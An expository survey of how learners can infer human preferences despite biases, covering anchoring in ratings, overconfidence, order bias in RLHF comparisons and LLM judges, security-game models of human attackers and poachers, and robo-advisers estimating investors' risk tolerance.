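Suppose someone thinks a film deserves 5 out of 10, but she has just given another film a 9. If the previous rating has weight a = 0.3, she reports 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2. Given a and the order of her ratings, a learner can recover her true judgement by calculating (6.2 − 0.3 × 9) / 0.7 = 5.

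The learner can estimate a if she rates films in random order. Her true judgements of successive films are then unrelated, so over a long series the correlation between successive ratings equals a, unless something else, such as a lasting mood, also links them. But correcting with the wrong a can cause a larger error than the anchoring itself. If her a is really 0.1, she reports 5.4, and a correction that assumes 0.3 gives 3.9.

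Random order can also make the correction unnecessary. Suppose many people rate the film, each in a different random order, and their previous ratings average 6. The film's average rating is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.3, and a film that deserves an 8 averages 7.4. Both averages move 30% of the way towards 6, so the films are still ranked correctly, even though the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.1. But this doesn't help an assistant that learns from one person who rates each film once.

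### Ratings that follow a recommendation

In recommender systems, the anchor is often the rating that the system predicts. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers artificially raised or lowered this prediction. Changing it by one star moved people's own ratings of films, television shows, songs and jokes by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect appeared even when people had just watched the show, so uncertain memory can't fully explain it. In another experiment, an extra star raised what people would pay for a song by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first.

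Anchoring also makes the system look more accurate than it is. With a = 0.35, someone who thinks a film deserves 3 stars but sees a prediction of 5 will give it 3.7. The prediction was wrong by 2 stars, but the measured error is only 1.3.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tried to correct such ratings afterwards and found this "very problematic", probably because the strength of anchoring varies between users and items. Changing the display is more promising. According to Adomavicius and colleagues, graphical predictions caused less anchoring than numbers, though none of the seven displays tested removed it. Lists of recommended items without ratings caused no discernible bias.

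### Ratings that follow other ratings

When people judge a series of items, the previous judgement can bias the next one in either direction. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, predicted each worker's label from the worker's previous label and an estimate of the right answer. When workers scored machine translations, the previous score had a weight of 0.03 among careful workers and 0.19 among workers whose scores failed quality checks. Among the careful workers, the weight fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third.

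In two yes-or-no tasks, the effect was negative, meaning workers tended to switch answers. They may have contrasted each item with the last one, or expected the answers to alternate. In the anchoring model, the parameter a would have to be negative, and a correction that assumed it was positive would increase the error.

All the workers who scored a given batch of translations saw it in the same order, so averaging their scores didn't remove the bias. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one when one worker scored them, and still 0.12 higher with 15 workers. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate random order for each worker.

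*AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022) looked for similar effects in 26,174 admissions decisions by 117 reviewers at a large US university. The more decisions a reviewer had made since last accepting someone, the less likely they were to accept the next applicant (correlation −0.25). But strict reviewers have longer runs of rejections and also accept fewer people, so this correlation could arise even if no decision influenced the next.

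The researchers' correction used the length of the run to estimate whether a reviewer was anchored. If so, a machine learning classifier could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Agreement with the admissions committee's final decisions rose by about 2%. However, the researchers had trained the classifier on those decisions, which it predicted with 98% accuracy, so giving it more influence would probably have raised agreement even if nobody was anchored.

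In a second study, 90 crowd workers read product reviews and said whether they were interested in each product. Their answers were scored against the reviewer's own rating, so a worker with no interest in a book that the reviewer loved counted as mistaken. Agreement with the reviewers' ratings was 7% higher than in random order when an algorithm learned which review to show next, and 3% higher when strong and weak products alternated. Reviewers' ratings are a poor standard for a learner trying to find out what each worker likes.

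Suggestions from AI systems can act as anchors too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to enter a correction for each error they flagged. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors. A learner that used one value of a for everyone would not capture these differences between people.

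### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three errors. Overprecision means being too certain of one's beliefs. Overestimation means thinking one performs better, or has more control, than one does. Overplacement means ranking oneself too highly against other people. A person can make one of these errors without making another. For example, a chess player may know she is the weakest in her club and still be too sure who will win tonight's match.

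A simple model of overprecision multiplies the log-odds of an event, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 1.5 changes probabilities as follows:

| True chance | Believed chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 95% | 98.8% |

Suppose the delivery robot's operator is risk-neutral but overprecise, and she is indifferent about taking a shortcut with a 5% chance of a collision and a gain of 1 otherwise. She believes the chance is 1.2%, so she must value a collision at about −83. A learner that assumes she knows the true chance infers a value of only −19. When she overweighted small probabilities, the learner instead overestimated how bad a collision was for her.

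The two biases can also cancel out. If she stretches the log-odds by a factor of 1.5 when she judges a risk and shrinks them by a third when she chooses, she behaves exactly like someone with neither bias. To detect them, the learner would have to ask her how likely she thinks a collision is.

Overestimating one's control needs a different formula, because it raises the believed chance of success even when success is unlikely. One option is to move the believed chance a fraction c of the way from the true chance to certainty. With c = 0.5, a 90% chance becomes 95% and a 30% chance becomes 65%, whereas overprecision would lower the 30% to 22%. For example, a cook might carry soup through a puddle to save time worth 1 unit of reward, with a 10% chance of slipping. If she believes the chance is 5%, she will cross as long as the penalty for losing the soup is less than 19 units. A learner that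 sees her cross but assumes she believes the chance is 10% will infer a penalty of at most 9 units.

Overplacement matters when the outcome depends on beating others. Suppose ten equally good players can each pay $20 to enter a contest with a $100 prize. Someone who thinks she has a 25% chance of winning will enter for the money. If the learner assumes she knows her chance is 10%, it will infer that she enjoys competing enough to accept an average loss of $10.

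When people rate a language model's answers, overprecision looks like low noise. Under noisy rationality, the log-odds of preferring one answer are θ times the difference in reward. If a rater reports her confidence and overstates those log-odds by a factor of 1.5, the effect is the same as multiplying θ by 1.5. Her ranking of the answers stays the same, but her ratings get too much weight when a learner pools them with other people's.

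### Order, length and framing in comparisons

People who compare two answers may favour the one they see first. An observation model can represent this with a bonus b for the first answer. With θ = 1 and σ as the logistic function,

P(first answer chosen) = σ(R_first − R_second + b)

If raters choose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, b is about 0.41. The bonus matters less when one answer is clearly better. If the rewards differ by 3, it raises the better answer's share only from 95% to 97%. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds cancels b, much as random order cancels anchoring.

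*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used this kind of averaging to check an evaluator trained on human comparisons. On average, the part of the evaluator's score that depended on order was 1.5 times as large as the part that depended on content. The content part alone matched human preferences 64.7% of the time.

Other recent measurements come from language models judging in place of people. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one judging model's benchmark score was 75.8 with the answers in one order and 29.6 in another. The effect of order was much smaller in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). When judges ranked five answers, the answer in each position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% by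 chance. The longer of two answers won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons, which may partly reflect better content.

A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), finds that the order of the answers affects such judges most when the answers are close in quality, as the formula predicts. It also describes a framing effect in which a word such as "more" or "less" in a maths question biases models' answers towards that word, even when the questions are logically equivalent. None of these figures measures how strongly the same features affect human raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions could also shift their preferences systematically, and that developers should test for this.

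### Lowering the rationality parameter

Instead of modelling each bias, a learner can give less weight to comparisons that seem biased. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a bias explains a person's choice of answer. They then set the rationality parameter separately for each comparison:

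θ = σ(k(t − D))

Here t is a threshold and k sets how sharply θ falls around it. On their larger data set, t was 0.4 and k was 30, so θ was 0.95 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.5. This has nearly the same effect as deleting the suspicious comparisons.

The judge considers the answer the person chose as well as the question. Someone who avoids a tempting mistake provides especially useful evidence, and discounting every answer to a tricky question would discard that evidence. When the researchers used only the question's bias risk, the benefit disappeared.

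They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. The smaller, BRU, has 205 questions on anchoring, overconfidence, sunk costs, the gambler's fallacy, the regression fallacy, neglect of base rates, insensitivity to sample size, and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together more likely than one of them alone). The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. They turned each question into a choice between an unbiased answer and a biased one, and simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times as often as the unbiased one.

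The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune the language model Mistral-7B. Before training, Mistral chose the unbiased answer to 42.4% of the CogBias test questions. Afterwards, the results depended on the mix of labels:

| Biased labels per unbiased label | Constant θ = 1 | θ set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

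Random values and constant values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all did about as badly as 1 with the three-to-one mix. On BRU, the method scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for the baselines. Its 8.3-point gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant, as the test set had only 21 questions. Training on CogBias did not significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The method also improved a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias.

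A constant θ fails because, if three out of four labels favour the biased answer, the learner gives that answer the higher reward whatever θ is. A lower θ only makes the estimated gap larger. Lowering θ for the biased labels alone can put the unbiased answer ahead, but in this example their θ must be less than a third of the θ for the unbiased labels.

### Discounting a bias or modelling its direction

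Lowering θ treats a biased choice as a noisy one, although a bias pushes choices in one direction. Suppose 60% of raters choose the first answer only because it comes first. At θ = 1, the learner infers a difference in reward of 0.41, and lowering θ to 0.5 raises this to 0.81. A model with the bonus b correctly infers no difference. Lowering θ for biased comparisons works only if the data also contain less biased ones that can outweigh them.

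Modelling the direction of a bias requires knowing it, however, and it can differ between tasks, as the translation and yes-or-no tasks show. Discounting biased choices requires only a judge that can recognise them. In the *Altering Rationality* experiments, the benefit of discounting depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The method improved on the constant-θ baseline by over 80 percentage points for the 21 CogBias biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy.

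A judge that can identify the biased answer can also nearly identify the right one. The researchers did not compare their method with training directly on the judge's choices, so it is unclear how much the human labels contributed. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias in CogBias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was systematically wrong. Preferences about the tone of a letter, for example, have no answer key from which to draw such examples.

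The judge may also be biased. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a judge's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it saw information about each item that included a wrong earlier label, though the other information changed too, so the label may not explain the whole drop. Horter and colleagues had their CogBias judge consider each pair in both orders, which guards against order effects. They also added random noise to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and calculated that the adjustments to θ still did more good than harm.

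Random noise is an easy test, because it doesn't make the judge err on the same comparisons as the raters. Language models can pick up human biases from their training data. *JABER* (2026), which studies data labelled by both people and AI, warns that agreement between labellers may reflect a shared bias. If raters and judge both favour long answers, for example, the judge will give full weight to the biased comparisons and may discount the sound ones.

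## Which model best predicts human attackers in security games?

Researchers who plan security patrols have compared prospect theory with other models on thousands of human choices, and some of their models have guided real patrols. Their task is narrower than reward inference because they want to predict and prevent attacks, and they usually assume they already know what each target is worth to an attacker.

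In a security game, a defender has too few guards for all the targets, so she assigns them at random and guards each target with some probability x. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, but doesn't know where the guards will be on the day. He picks one target, and receives a reward R if it is unguarded or a penalty P (a negative number) if it is guarded. His expected utility is

U = (1 − x)R + xP

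Early systems such as ARMOR, which planned patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, assumed that the attacker always chooses the target with the highest U.

### A plan for a perfect attacker

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested this assumption with an online game modelled on the airport's eight terminals. Players saw eight gates, three of which had guards, and chose one to open. In one version, the best plan against a perfect attacker was as follows:

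| Gate | Player's reward | Player's penalty | Chance of a guard | Defender's average score if attacked | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −10 | 42% | −4.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | 78% | 5.8 | 11% |
| 3 | 2 | −10 | 8% | −3.9 | 4% |
| 4 | 9 | −8 | 47% | 3.7 | 3% |
| 5 | 10 | −4 | 64% | 2.0 | 16% |
| 6 | 1 | −10 | 0% | −6.0 | 8% |
| 7 | 10 | −5 | 60% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0% | −1.0 | 27% |

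Every gate has an expected utility of about 1 for the player. The theory assumes that a perfect attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and opens gate 2, because the defender could make that gate strictly the best by guarding it very slightly less. She therefore expects 5.8 points. The 90 players instead spread their choices over all eight gates, which gives her an average of about −0.2. An attacker who opens gate 6 instead of gate 2 loses nothing but lowers the defender's score by nearly 12 points.

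### Three models of the attacker

In Yang and colleagues' prospect-theory model, the attacker chooses the target with the highest value of

w(1 − x)v(R) + w(x)v(P)

where v and w are the value and weighting functions from 1992. They set the reference point at zero and used a weighting exponent of 0.64 for both gains and losses.

Quantal response applies noisy rationality to expected utility:

P(attack on i) ∝ exp(λUᵢ)

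Here λ is the noise parameter, not the loss-aversion coefficient. If two targets have expected utilities of 4 and 2 and λ is 0.5, the attacker chooses the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. If the defender guards the first target more heavily, so that its utility falls to 3, the attacker chooses it 62% of the time. An attacker who always maximized expected utility would choose the first target every time until its utility fell below 2.

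The third model, subjective utility quantal response, keeps the exponential but replaces expected utility with a weighted sum:

P(attack on i) ∝ exp(w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ)

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) introduced this version and estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, another ten percentage points of coverage reduce a target's odds of attack by about 63%, and the reward must rise by almost three points to offset that. Unlike the other two models, this one never multiplies an outcome by its probability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may use simple rules of this kind when they have many numbers to compare.

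### Prospect theory against quantal response

Yang and colleagues first fitted the models to the choices of 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They then recruited new players for the main experiment, which combined seven sets of payoffs with ten patrol plans. Between 80 and 91 people played each of the 70 games. Each point was worth one cent, and players didn't learn how they had done until the end.

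The models predicted the new players' choices as follows:

| Model | Players who chose the gate it ranked first | Distance between predicted and actual shares |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect attacker | 33% | 0.76 |
| Prospect theory, standard values | 29% | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, fitted values | 29% | 0.81 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 33% | 0.22 |

The second column shows that players' favourite gates matched expected utility slightly better than prospect theory, even after Yang and colleagues had fitted prospect theory's parameters to this game. The much larger gap in the last column is not a fair test of prospect theory, because their version had no noise. It put every player at one gate, so it couldn't match the shares when players spread out. The perfect-attacker model, which also has no noise, scores almost as badly as prospect theory even though it ranks the gates exactly as quantal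 response does. The experiment didn't include a noisy version of prospect theory like the one Kwon and colleagues later used for robots.

The models also produced different patrols. In the game with the eight gates above, the players' choices imply these average scores for the defender:

| Attacker the plan assumes | Defender's average score |
|---|---|
| Perfect | −0.2 |
| Prospect theory, standard values | −0.9 |
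| Prospect theory, fitted values | −0.2 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 1.4 |
| None (the plan makes the worst case as good as possible) | −0.2 |

Quantal-response plans did significantly better than plans for a perfect attacker in six of the seven sets of payoffs, and better than plans based on standard prospect theory in all seven. They also beat COBRA, an earlier method that allowed for anchoring and small errors, in five. When Yang and colleagues let the standard prospect-theory attacker choose any gate whose value was close to the best, quantal-response plans did better in only four. This suggests that much of the theory's disadvantage came from leaving out people's errors.

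Quantal response also had a weakness. In two further games, more than 10% of players attacked the least guarded gate, where the defender had a lot to lose. When the researchers added a bonus for that gate to the model, the new plan guarded it better and nobody attacked it.

### Planning without a detailed model

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, questioned whether the defender needs to model people's errors. Their method, MATCH, plans for a perfect attacker but limits the damage if he chooses another target. The defender may lose at most β times as much as the attacker gives up. With β = 1, an attacker who gives up half a point can lower her payoff by no more than half a point. This rules out the plan in the first table, where the attacker gives up nothing by moving from gate 2 to gate 6. At β = 0 the method guards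 against the worst case, and with a very large β it gives the plan for a perfect attacker.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response on 104 sets of payoffs, using 8,823 games played by 363 people. On the 100 new sets, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the rest. MATCH's β was fixed at 1 without tuning.

One reason was that quantal response predicted poorly. A statistical test rejected its predicted shares in 83 of the 100 sets. Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ separately for 15 sets in which MATCH had won, and the values ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39. When quantal response used these tailored values, MATCH still won in eight sets and tied in seven. The comparison somewhat favours MATCH because the researchers chose the 15 sets from its earlier wins, but a badly chosen λ is unlikely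 to explain most of the difference.

### A few fitted weights

Nguyen and colleagues thought that quantal response described the noise in attackers' choices correctly, and that the problem was its use of expected utility. They estimated their model's three weights from only ten games, played by 33 people, and tested it on Pita and colleagues' 100 sets of payoffs. Its predictions passed the statistical test for 51% of the sets, compared with 8% for quantal response with a λ of 0.76. Adding the defender's rewards and penalties as two more features lowered the model's pass rate to 44%.

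Gates 6 and 8 in the first table illustrate what the subjective model can capture. Neither had a guard, so both offered a certain reward of 1, and their penalties of −10 and −3 could never apply. Expected utility and prospect theory therefore treat the two gates as identical. Yet 24 players chose gate 8 and only seven chose gate 6. The subjective model counts the penalty even when it is impossible, and predicts a ratio of 2.9 to 1, close to the actual 3.4 to 1. (It does less well on the game as a whole. It predicts that 53% of players will choose gate 8, about twice the true share, and plain quantal response comes closer overall.)

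A defender can use such a model without asking whether attackers really mind an impossible penalty. But an assistant that interpreted the model's weights as people's values might make an effort to spare someone a penalty that could never happen.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the model to plan patrols, and compared them with MATCH in 22 sets of payoffs for each group of players:

| Players and game | Subjective model better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
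|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. Their choices were closer to perfect rationality than the online workers' (λ of 0.91 versus 0.77). The subjective model still beat the perfect-attacker plan in all 22 sets, significantly so in 19 of them. The weights changed with the players and the size of the game, and the last two rows suggest that re-estimating them is worthwhile.

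These results don't show that modelling is better than robust planning in general. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the subjective utility function and tuned its β, the subjective model won only five times, lost three times and tied 14 times. A designer can therefore combine the two approaches, using fitted weights to describe what attracts attackers and a robust plan to limit the damage when attackers don't behave as the weights predict.

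### When attackers come back

Poachers return to the same park many times, so they can learn from their earlier attempts, and rangers can learn from the attacks. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) studied this with an online game in which players placed a snare in one of 25 cells of a park that nine rangers protected. Each group played five rounds over several weeks, and about 38 people per group completed all five. After every round, the researchers refitted a model to the attacks so far and used it to plan the next patrols.

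The subjective model went wrong after the first round. On one map, its fitted weights were 2.9 for coverage and −0.19 for reward, which would mean that poachers preferred cells with more ranger coverage and fewer animals. Kar and colleagues prove that if the coverage weight is positive, the defender's best plan is a fixed patrol, which leaves the same cells unprotected every time.

They blame the model's assumption that people weight probabilities linearly. When they added a flexible weighting curve, the coverage weight became negative, as it should be. But the curve was the reverse of prospect theory's. With the parameters they estimated on one map, a 10% chance of meeting a ranger counts as about 3%, and a 70% chance as 82%, whereas prospect theory's 1992 curve for losses would raise the 10% to 17%.

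This is evidence against building the 1992 curve into an attacker model, but weaker evidence about how poachers perceive probabilities. All the first-round data came from a single patrol plan, which put more rangers where there were more animals. The model may therefore not have fully separated the effects of rangers and animals, and a curve can absorb some of the resulting error. Giving animal density and distance separate weights, instead of combining them into one reward, also roughly halved the prediction error.

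Players' past results also seemed to affect their choices. Of the players who succeeded in one round, 75% attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. Some of this difference could arise without learning, because players who prefer lightly guarded cells succeed more often and may keep that preference.

Kar and colleagues' own model, SHARP, combines the weighting curve with a measure of how often attacks on similar cells have succeeded. In their example, a run of successes makes a cell about three times as likely to attract an attack relative to the others. SHARP gives this measure less influence in early rounds, when players have faced few levels of coverage.

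That caution improved the defender's results. In the second round on one map, the subjective model with a weighting curve gave the defender an average of −5.26, while a plan that guarded against the worst case without assuming anything about the poachers scored −0.18 and SHARP scored −0.10. On another map, the subjective model needed all five rounds to make up its early losses. SHARP did significantly better than the other models throughout. More data on attacks under the same patrols would not have prevented the early failures, because the models had to predict responses to levels of coverage that players had hardly seen.

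### From games to poaching data

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) applied these models in real parks. Its first version used the subjective model with a separate set of weights for each attack, an approach that performed worst in Kar and colleagues' experiment. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how machine learning then replaced it. A 2016 version added hidden variables for poaching that rangers had missed, but it was brittle in practice. By 2017, researchers had built a faster, more accurate model from a collection of decision trees and tried it in a month-long field test.

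Real parks lack much of the information that the games provide. The games record every choice, but rangers see only the snares they find, and they miss many. Suppose a cell has a 30% chance of containing snares, and a patrol would find them 40% of the time if they were there. After a patrol finds nothing, the chance is still about 20%, but a naive model would treat the cell as safe. Poachers also aren't shown the coverage probabilities, and the value of a cell to them depends on terrain, roads and prices as well as animals.

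Field tests have mostly checked whether the predictions rank areas correctly. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park first visited two predicted hotspots that they had rarely patrolled, then spent eight months checking 27 areas with high or low predicted risk. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes a test in Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park, that divided areas into three risk groups. Rangers found poaching in 38 cells over five months. Finding more snares where the model predicts them is useful, but it doesn't show that poaching fell as a result.

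Kong and colleagues' newest predictor, WildFlow, starts from a simple linear forecast and uses a neural network to adjust it for conditions in neighbouring cells. They tested it on past patrol records, using a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Model | Murchison Falls | Queen Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.367 | 0.186 |
| Graph neural network | 0.384 | 0.162 |
| WildFlow | 0.411 | 0.205 |

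All three models allow for snares that rangers miss. Without this allowance, WildFlow's average at Murchison Falls drops to about 0.30, well below logistic regression. In this comparison, accounting well for missed snares improved predictions more than using a complex model of where poachers go.

Logistic regression is also very similar to the subjective model, since both put a weighted sum of features through an exponential. Its features here are rainfall, elevation, distance to towns and last month's patrols instead of stated rewards and penalties. Kong and colleagues didn't test prospect theory or the older attacker models on these data, so the results don't show how much accuracy those models would lose.

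### What security planners use now

PAWS reached more users through SMART, software in which rangers record their patrols. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that SMART's latest update included PAWS, and the organisation behind the software, also called SMART, has described a field test in a Belize reserve. ATTA's *Open-source tools drive anti-poaching gains in Africa* (2025) says that SMART formed an alliance with EarthRanger, another open-source platform, and that such tools now serve thousands of protected areas. It is unclear how many of these areas use PAWS's predictions rather than SMART's basic record-keeping. WildFlow was not yet in routine use in August 2025, when Kong and colleagues were planning pilots in Uganda and Nigeria.

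Researchers still use game theory. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) predicts poachers' behaviour with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, and then plans patrols that allow for uncertainty about that behaviour.

Quantal response is also still used outside conservation. According to *Beyond Best Response* (2026), it was first used in the field for security in PROTECT, a patrol-planning system, but nobody had yet evaluated it for decoys that defend computer-controlled physical systems. The paper examines whether planning for an imperfect attacker helps there, and whether it still helps when the estimate of λ is wrong. Decoys are unusual because the defender is trying to cause the attacker's mistakes, so a model of those mistakes determines what she builds as well as where she puts her guards.

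## Can risk tolerance be read from an investor's portfolio?

Automated investment advisers, or robo-advisers, build and rebalance portfolios with little human involvement. To decide how much of a client's savings to put into shares, they need an estimate of how much risk she will accept.

Most estimates of an investor's risk tolerance come from a questionnaire. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes how Wealthfront asked clients how they would react to a large market fall, and whether they cared more about making gains, avoiding losses or both equally. Wealthfront combined the answers with facts such as the years left until retirement. But people accept more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones, and different questionnaires can give different results. When Yook and Everett gave the same investors six standard questionnaires in 2003, the scores correlated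 only weakly. Researchers have therefore tried to infer risk tolerance from what people do with their money.

### Working backwards from a portfolio

The usual starting point is the mean-variance model, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. Suppose an investor divides her money between a safe asset and shares. If she puts a share w of it into shares, the model assumes that she maximises

w·m − (A/2)·w²σ²

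Here m is the expected excess return, meaning how much more she expects shares to earn than the safe asset. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the return on shares, and A is her risk aversion. The best w is

w = m / (Aσ²), so A = m / (wσ²)

If an investor holds half her money in shares and expects an excess return of 5% with a volatility of 18%, her risk aversion is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.18²), or about 3.1. If she expects an excess return of 3%, the same portfolio implies a risk aversion of about 1.9. The learner therefore cannot work out her risk aversion from the portfolio without knowing what return she expects.

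The mistake is harmless while nothing changes, because an adviser that assumes a forecast of 5% and a risk aversion of 3.1 will recommend the portfolio she already has. But if the adviser convinces her that 5% is the right forecast, she will want 83% in shares, and the adviser will still recommend 50%.

An investor's best portfolio stays the same if her risk aversion, A, and the excess return she expects on every asset both double. The learner therefore cannot determine A from her holdings, even with unlimited data on any number of assets, unless it also knows what returns she expects.

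### Learning from a stream of portfolios

Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, extend this calculation to portfolios of many assets that change over time. Inverse optimization means finding the objective for which an observed decision would be the best one. They estimate risk tolerance r, which is 1/A, so the investor with half her money in shares has an r of 0.32. After observing each new portfolio y, the learner chooses the r that minimises

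½(r − previous r)² + (η/√t) × ‖y − x(r)‖²

Here x(r) is the portfolio that the mean-variance model recommends for a given r, t counts the portfolios so far, and η sets the step size. The first term keeps the estimate near its previous value, and the second pulls it towards a value that explains the new portfolio. Suppose the previous estimate was 0.5, η is 1 and the investor holds half her money in shares. The estimate falls to 0.35 if this is the first portfolio and to 0.38 if it is the fourth. Yu and colleagues tried values of η from 100 upwards, which in this example would take the estimate almost exactly to 0.32 in one step. With such large values of η, the estimate follows changes quickly but does little to average out mistakes.

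Yu and colleagues first tested the method on portfolios from an automated trading system with target returns of 10%, 20% or 30% a year. Higher targets generally led to higher estimates of r, as they should. But portfolios with more stocks led to lower estimates, which they attribute mainly to a numerical effect of spreading money over more stocks. When they then tested the method on seven mutual funds, they therefore also grouped the stocks into 11 sectors or a few statistical factors.

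The funds' average estimates came out in roughly the same order as their betas, which measure how strongly a fund moves with the market. This suggests that the method can rank portfolios by riskiness, but it is weaker evidence about anyone's attitude to risk. Two of the funds track the S&P 500 index, yet their estimated r varied between 0.2 and 0.5, equivalent to a risk aversion between 5 and 2. Index funds choose their holdings to match an index, not to suit a changing attitude to risk. The variation more plausibly comes from the data, since Yu and colleagues calculated expected returns from past prices and assumed that investors shared those expectations.

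### Asking the client to choose occasionally

An adviser can invest for a client most of the time and occasionally ask her to choose a portfolio herself, to learn her risk tolerance. Alsabah and colleagues study how often the adviser should ask. They assume that each choice takes her an hour, worth $29.51 at the median US income, or about 0.08% of an average account of $37,500. But if the adviser asks too rarely, she may end up with the wrong portfolio.

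Their algorithm treats markets with low, medium and high volatility separately, because a client's risk aversion may change with the market. In the main simulation, the client makes five choices in each kind of market. The algorithm averages the risk aversion that those choices imply, then invests without consulting her. The simulated clients made large mistakes. Their true risk aversion lay between about 4 and 17 on the scale used above, and the value implied by a single choice could be off by up to 6 in either direction, though it was right on average.

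Within two years, the adviser did almost as well as one that had known the client's risk aversion from the start. It also did better than clients who chose their own portfolio every month, even when their time cost nothing, because it averaged out much of the error in their choices.

Five questions are enough because a moderate error costs little. After five, the estimate is typically off by about 1.6. If a client's true risk aversion is 10 and the adviser estimates 11.6, then in the simulated medium-volatility market she holds 36% in shares instead of 42%. For her this is as bad as losing about 0.003% of her money a month, while another question would cost about thirty times that. (To be 95% sure of the exact value, one of the theoretical guarantees would require about 25,000 questions in each kind of market.)

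Averaging does not remove an error that the client makes every time. If she always expects a 3% return when the adviser assumes 5%, averaging five of her choices gives the same wrong estimate of her risk tolerance as using one. The company Betterment reported that its clients tended to take more risk after strong markets. Alsabah and colleagues model this kind of pattern as a change in risk aversion, but the clients may simply have expected higher returns.

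A client can also rate the advice instead of choosing a portfolio. *PreFER* (2026) treats her score as the probability that she would accept the advice. It shows that if she has an exponential utility function, an adviser can identify her current risk aversion from enough noisy scores.

### Asking questions with stated odds

An adviser who tells a client the probabilities doesn't have to guess her beliefs. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) use this approach with a list of candidate risk measures in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*. In their experiments, each candidate is a weighted average of the mean loss and conditional value-at-risk, a coherent risk measure that averages the worst outcomes.

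Suppose one candidate risk measure puts a quarter of the weight on the mean and three quarters on the average of the worst 70% of outcomes, and a second reverses these weights. A 35% chance of losing $1,000 has a mean loss of $350, and its worst 70% of outcomes average a loss of $500. The gamble is as bad as a certain loss of $462.50 under the first measure and $387.50 under the second. Asking the client to choose between the gamble and a certain loss of $425 distinguishes the two, because the client would take the certain loss under the first measure and the gamble under the second. Offering a certain loss of $300 would not, because the client would take it under both.

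The worse the client's answers are by a candidate's standard, the lower the probability the learner gives that candidate. In one version of the method, the learner then picks the question that best separates the two most probable candidates. Cheng and colleagues tested the learner on a simulated client, with 36 candidates and 500 possible questions. The learner needed up to 5,000 rounds of random questions before it gave the right candidate a high probability, but far fewer rounds of designed questions. It could be faster still if it changed its probabilities more sharply after each answer, but it then risked settling on the wrong candidate.

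In another simulation, the client's true risk measure fell between two of the listed candidates. A learner that designed its questions eventually settled on one of the closest candidates, while one that asked random questions did not reach a decision. But these simulated clients always answered consistently, and real clients may not.

*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses designed questions to estimate a utility function, then combines it with past returns to recommend a portfolio. This separates the two unknowns in the mean-variance rule, because the client supplies her risk attitude and the adviser supplies the forecast. The drawback is that, as with a questionnaire, the client answers questions without risking her savings.

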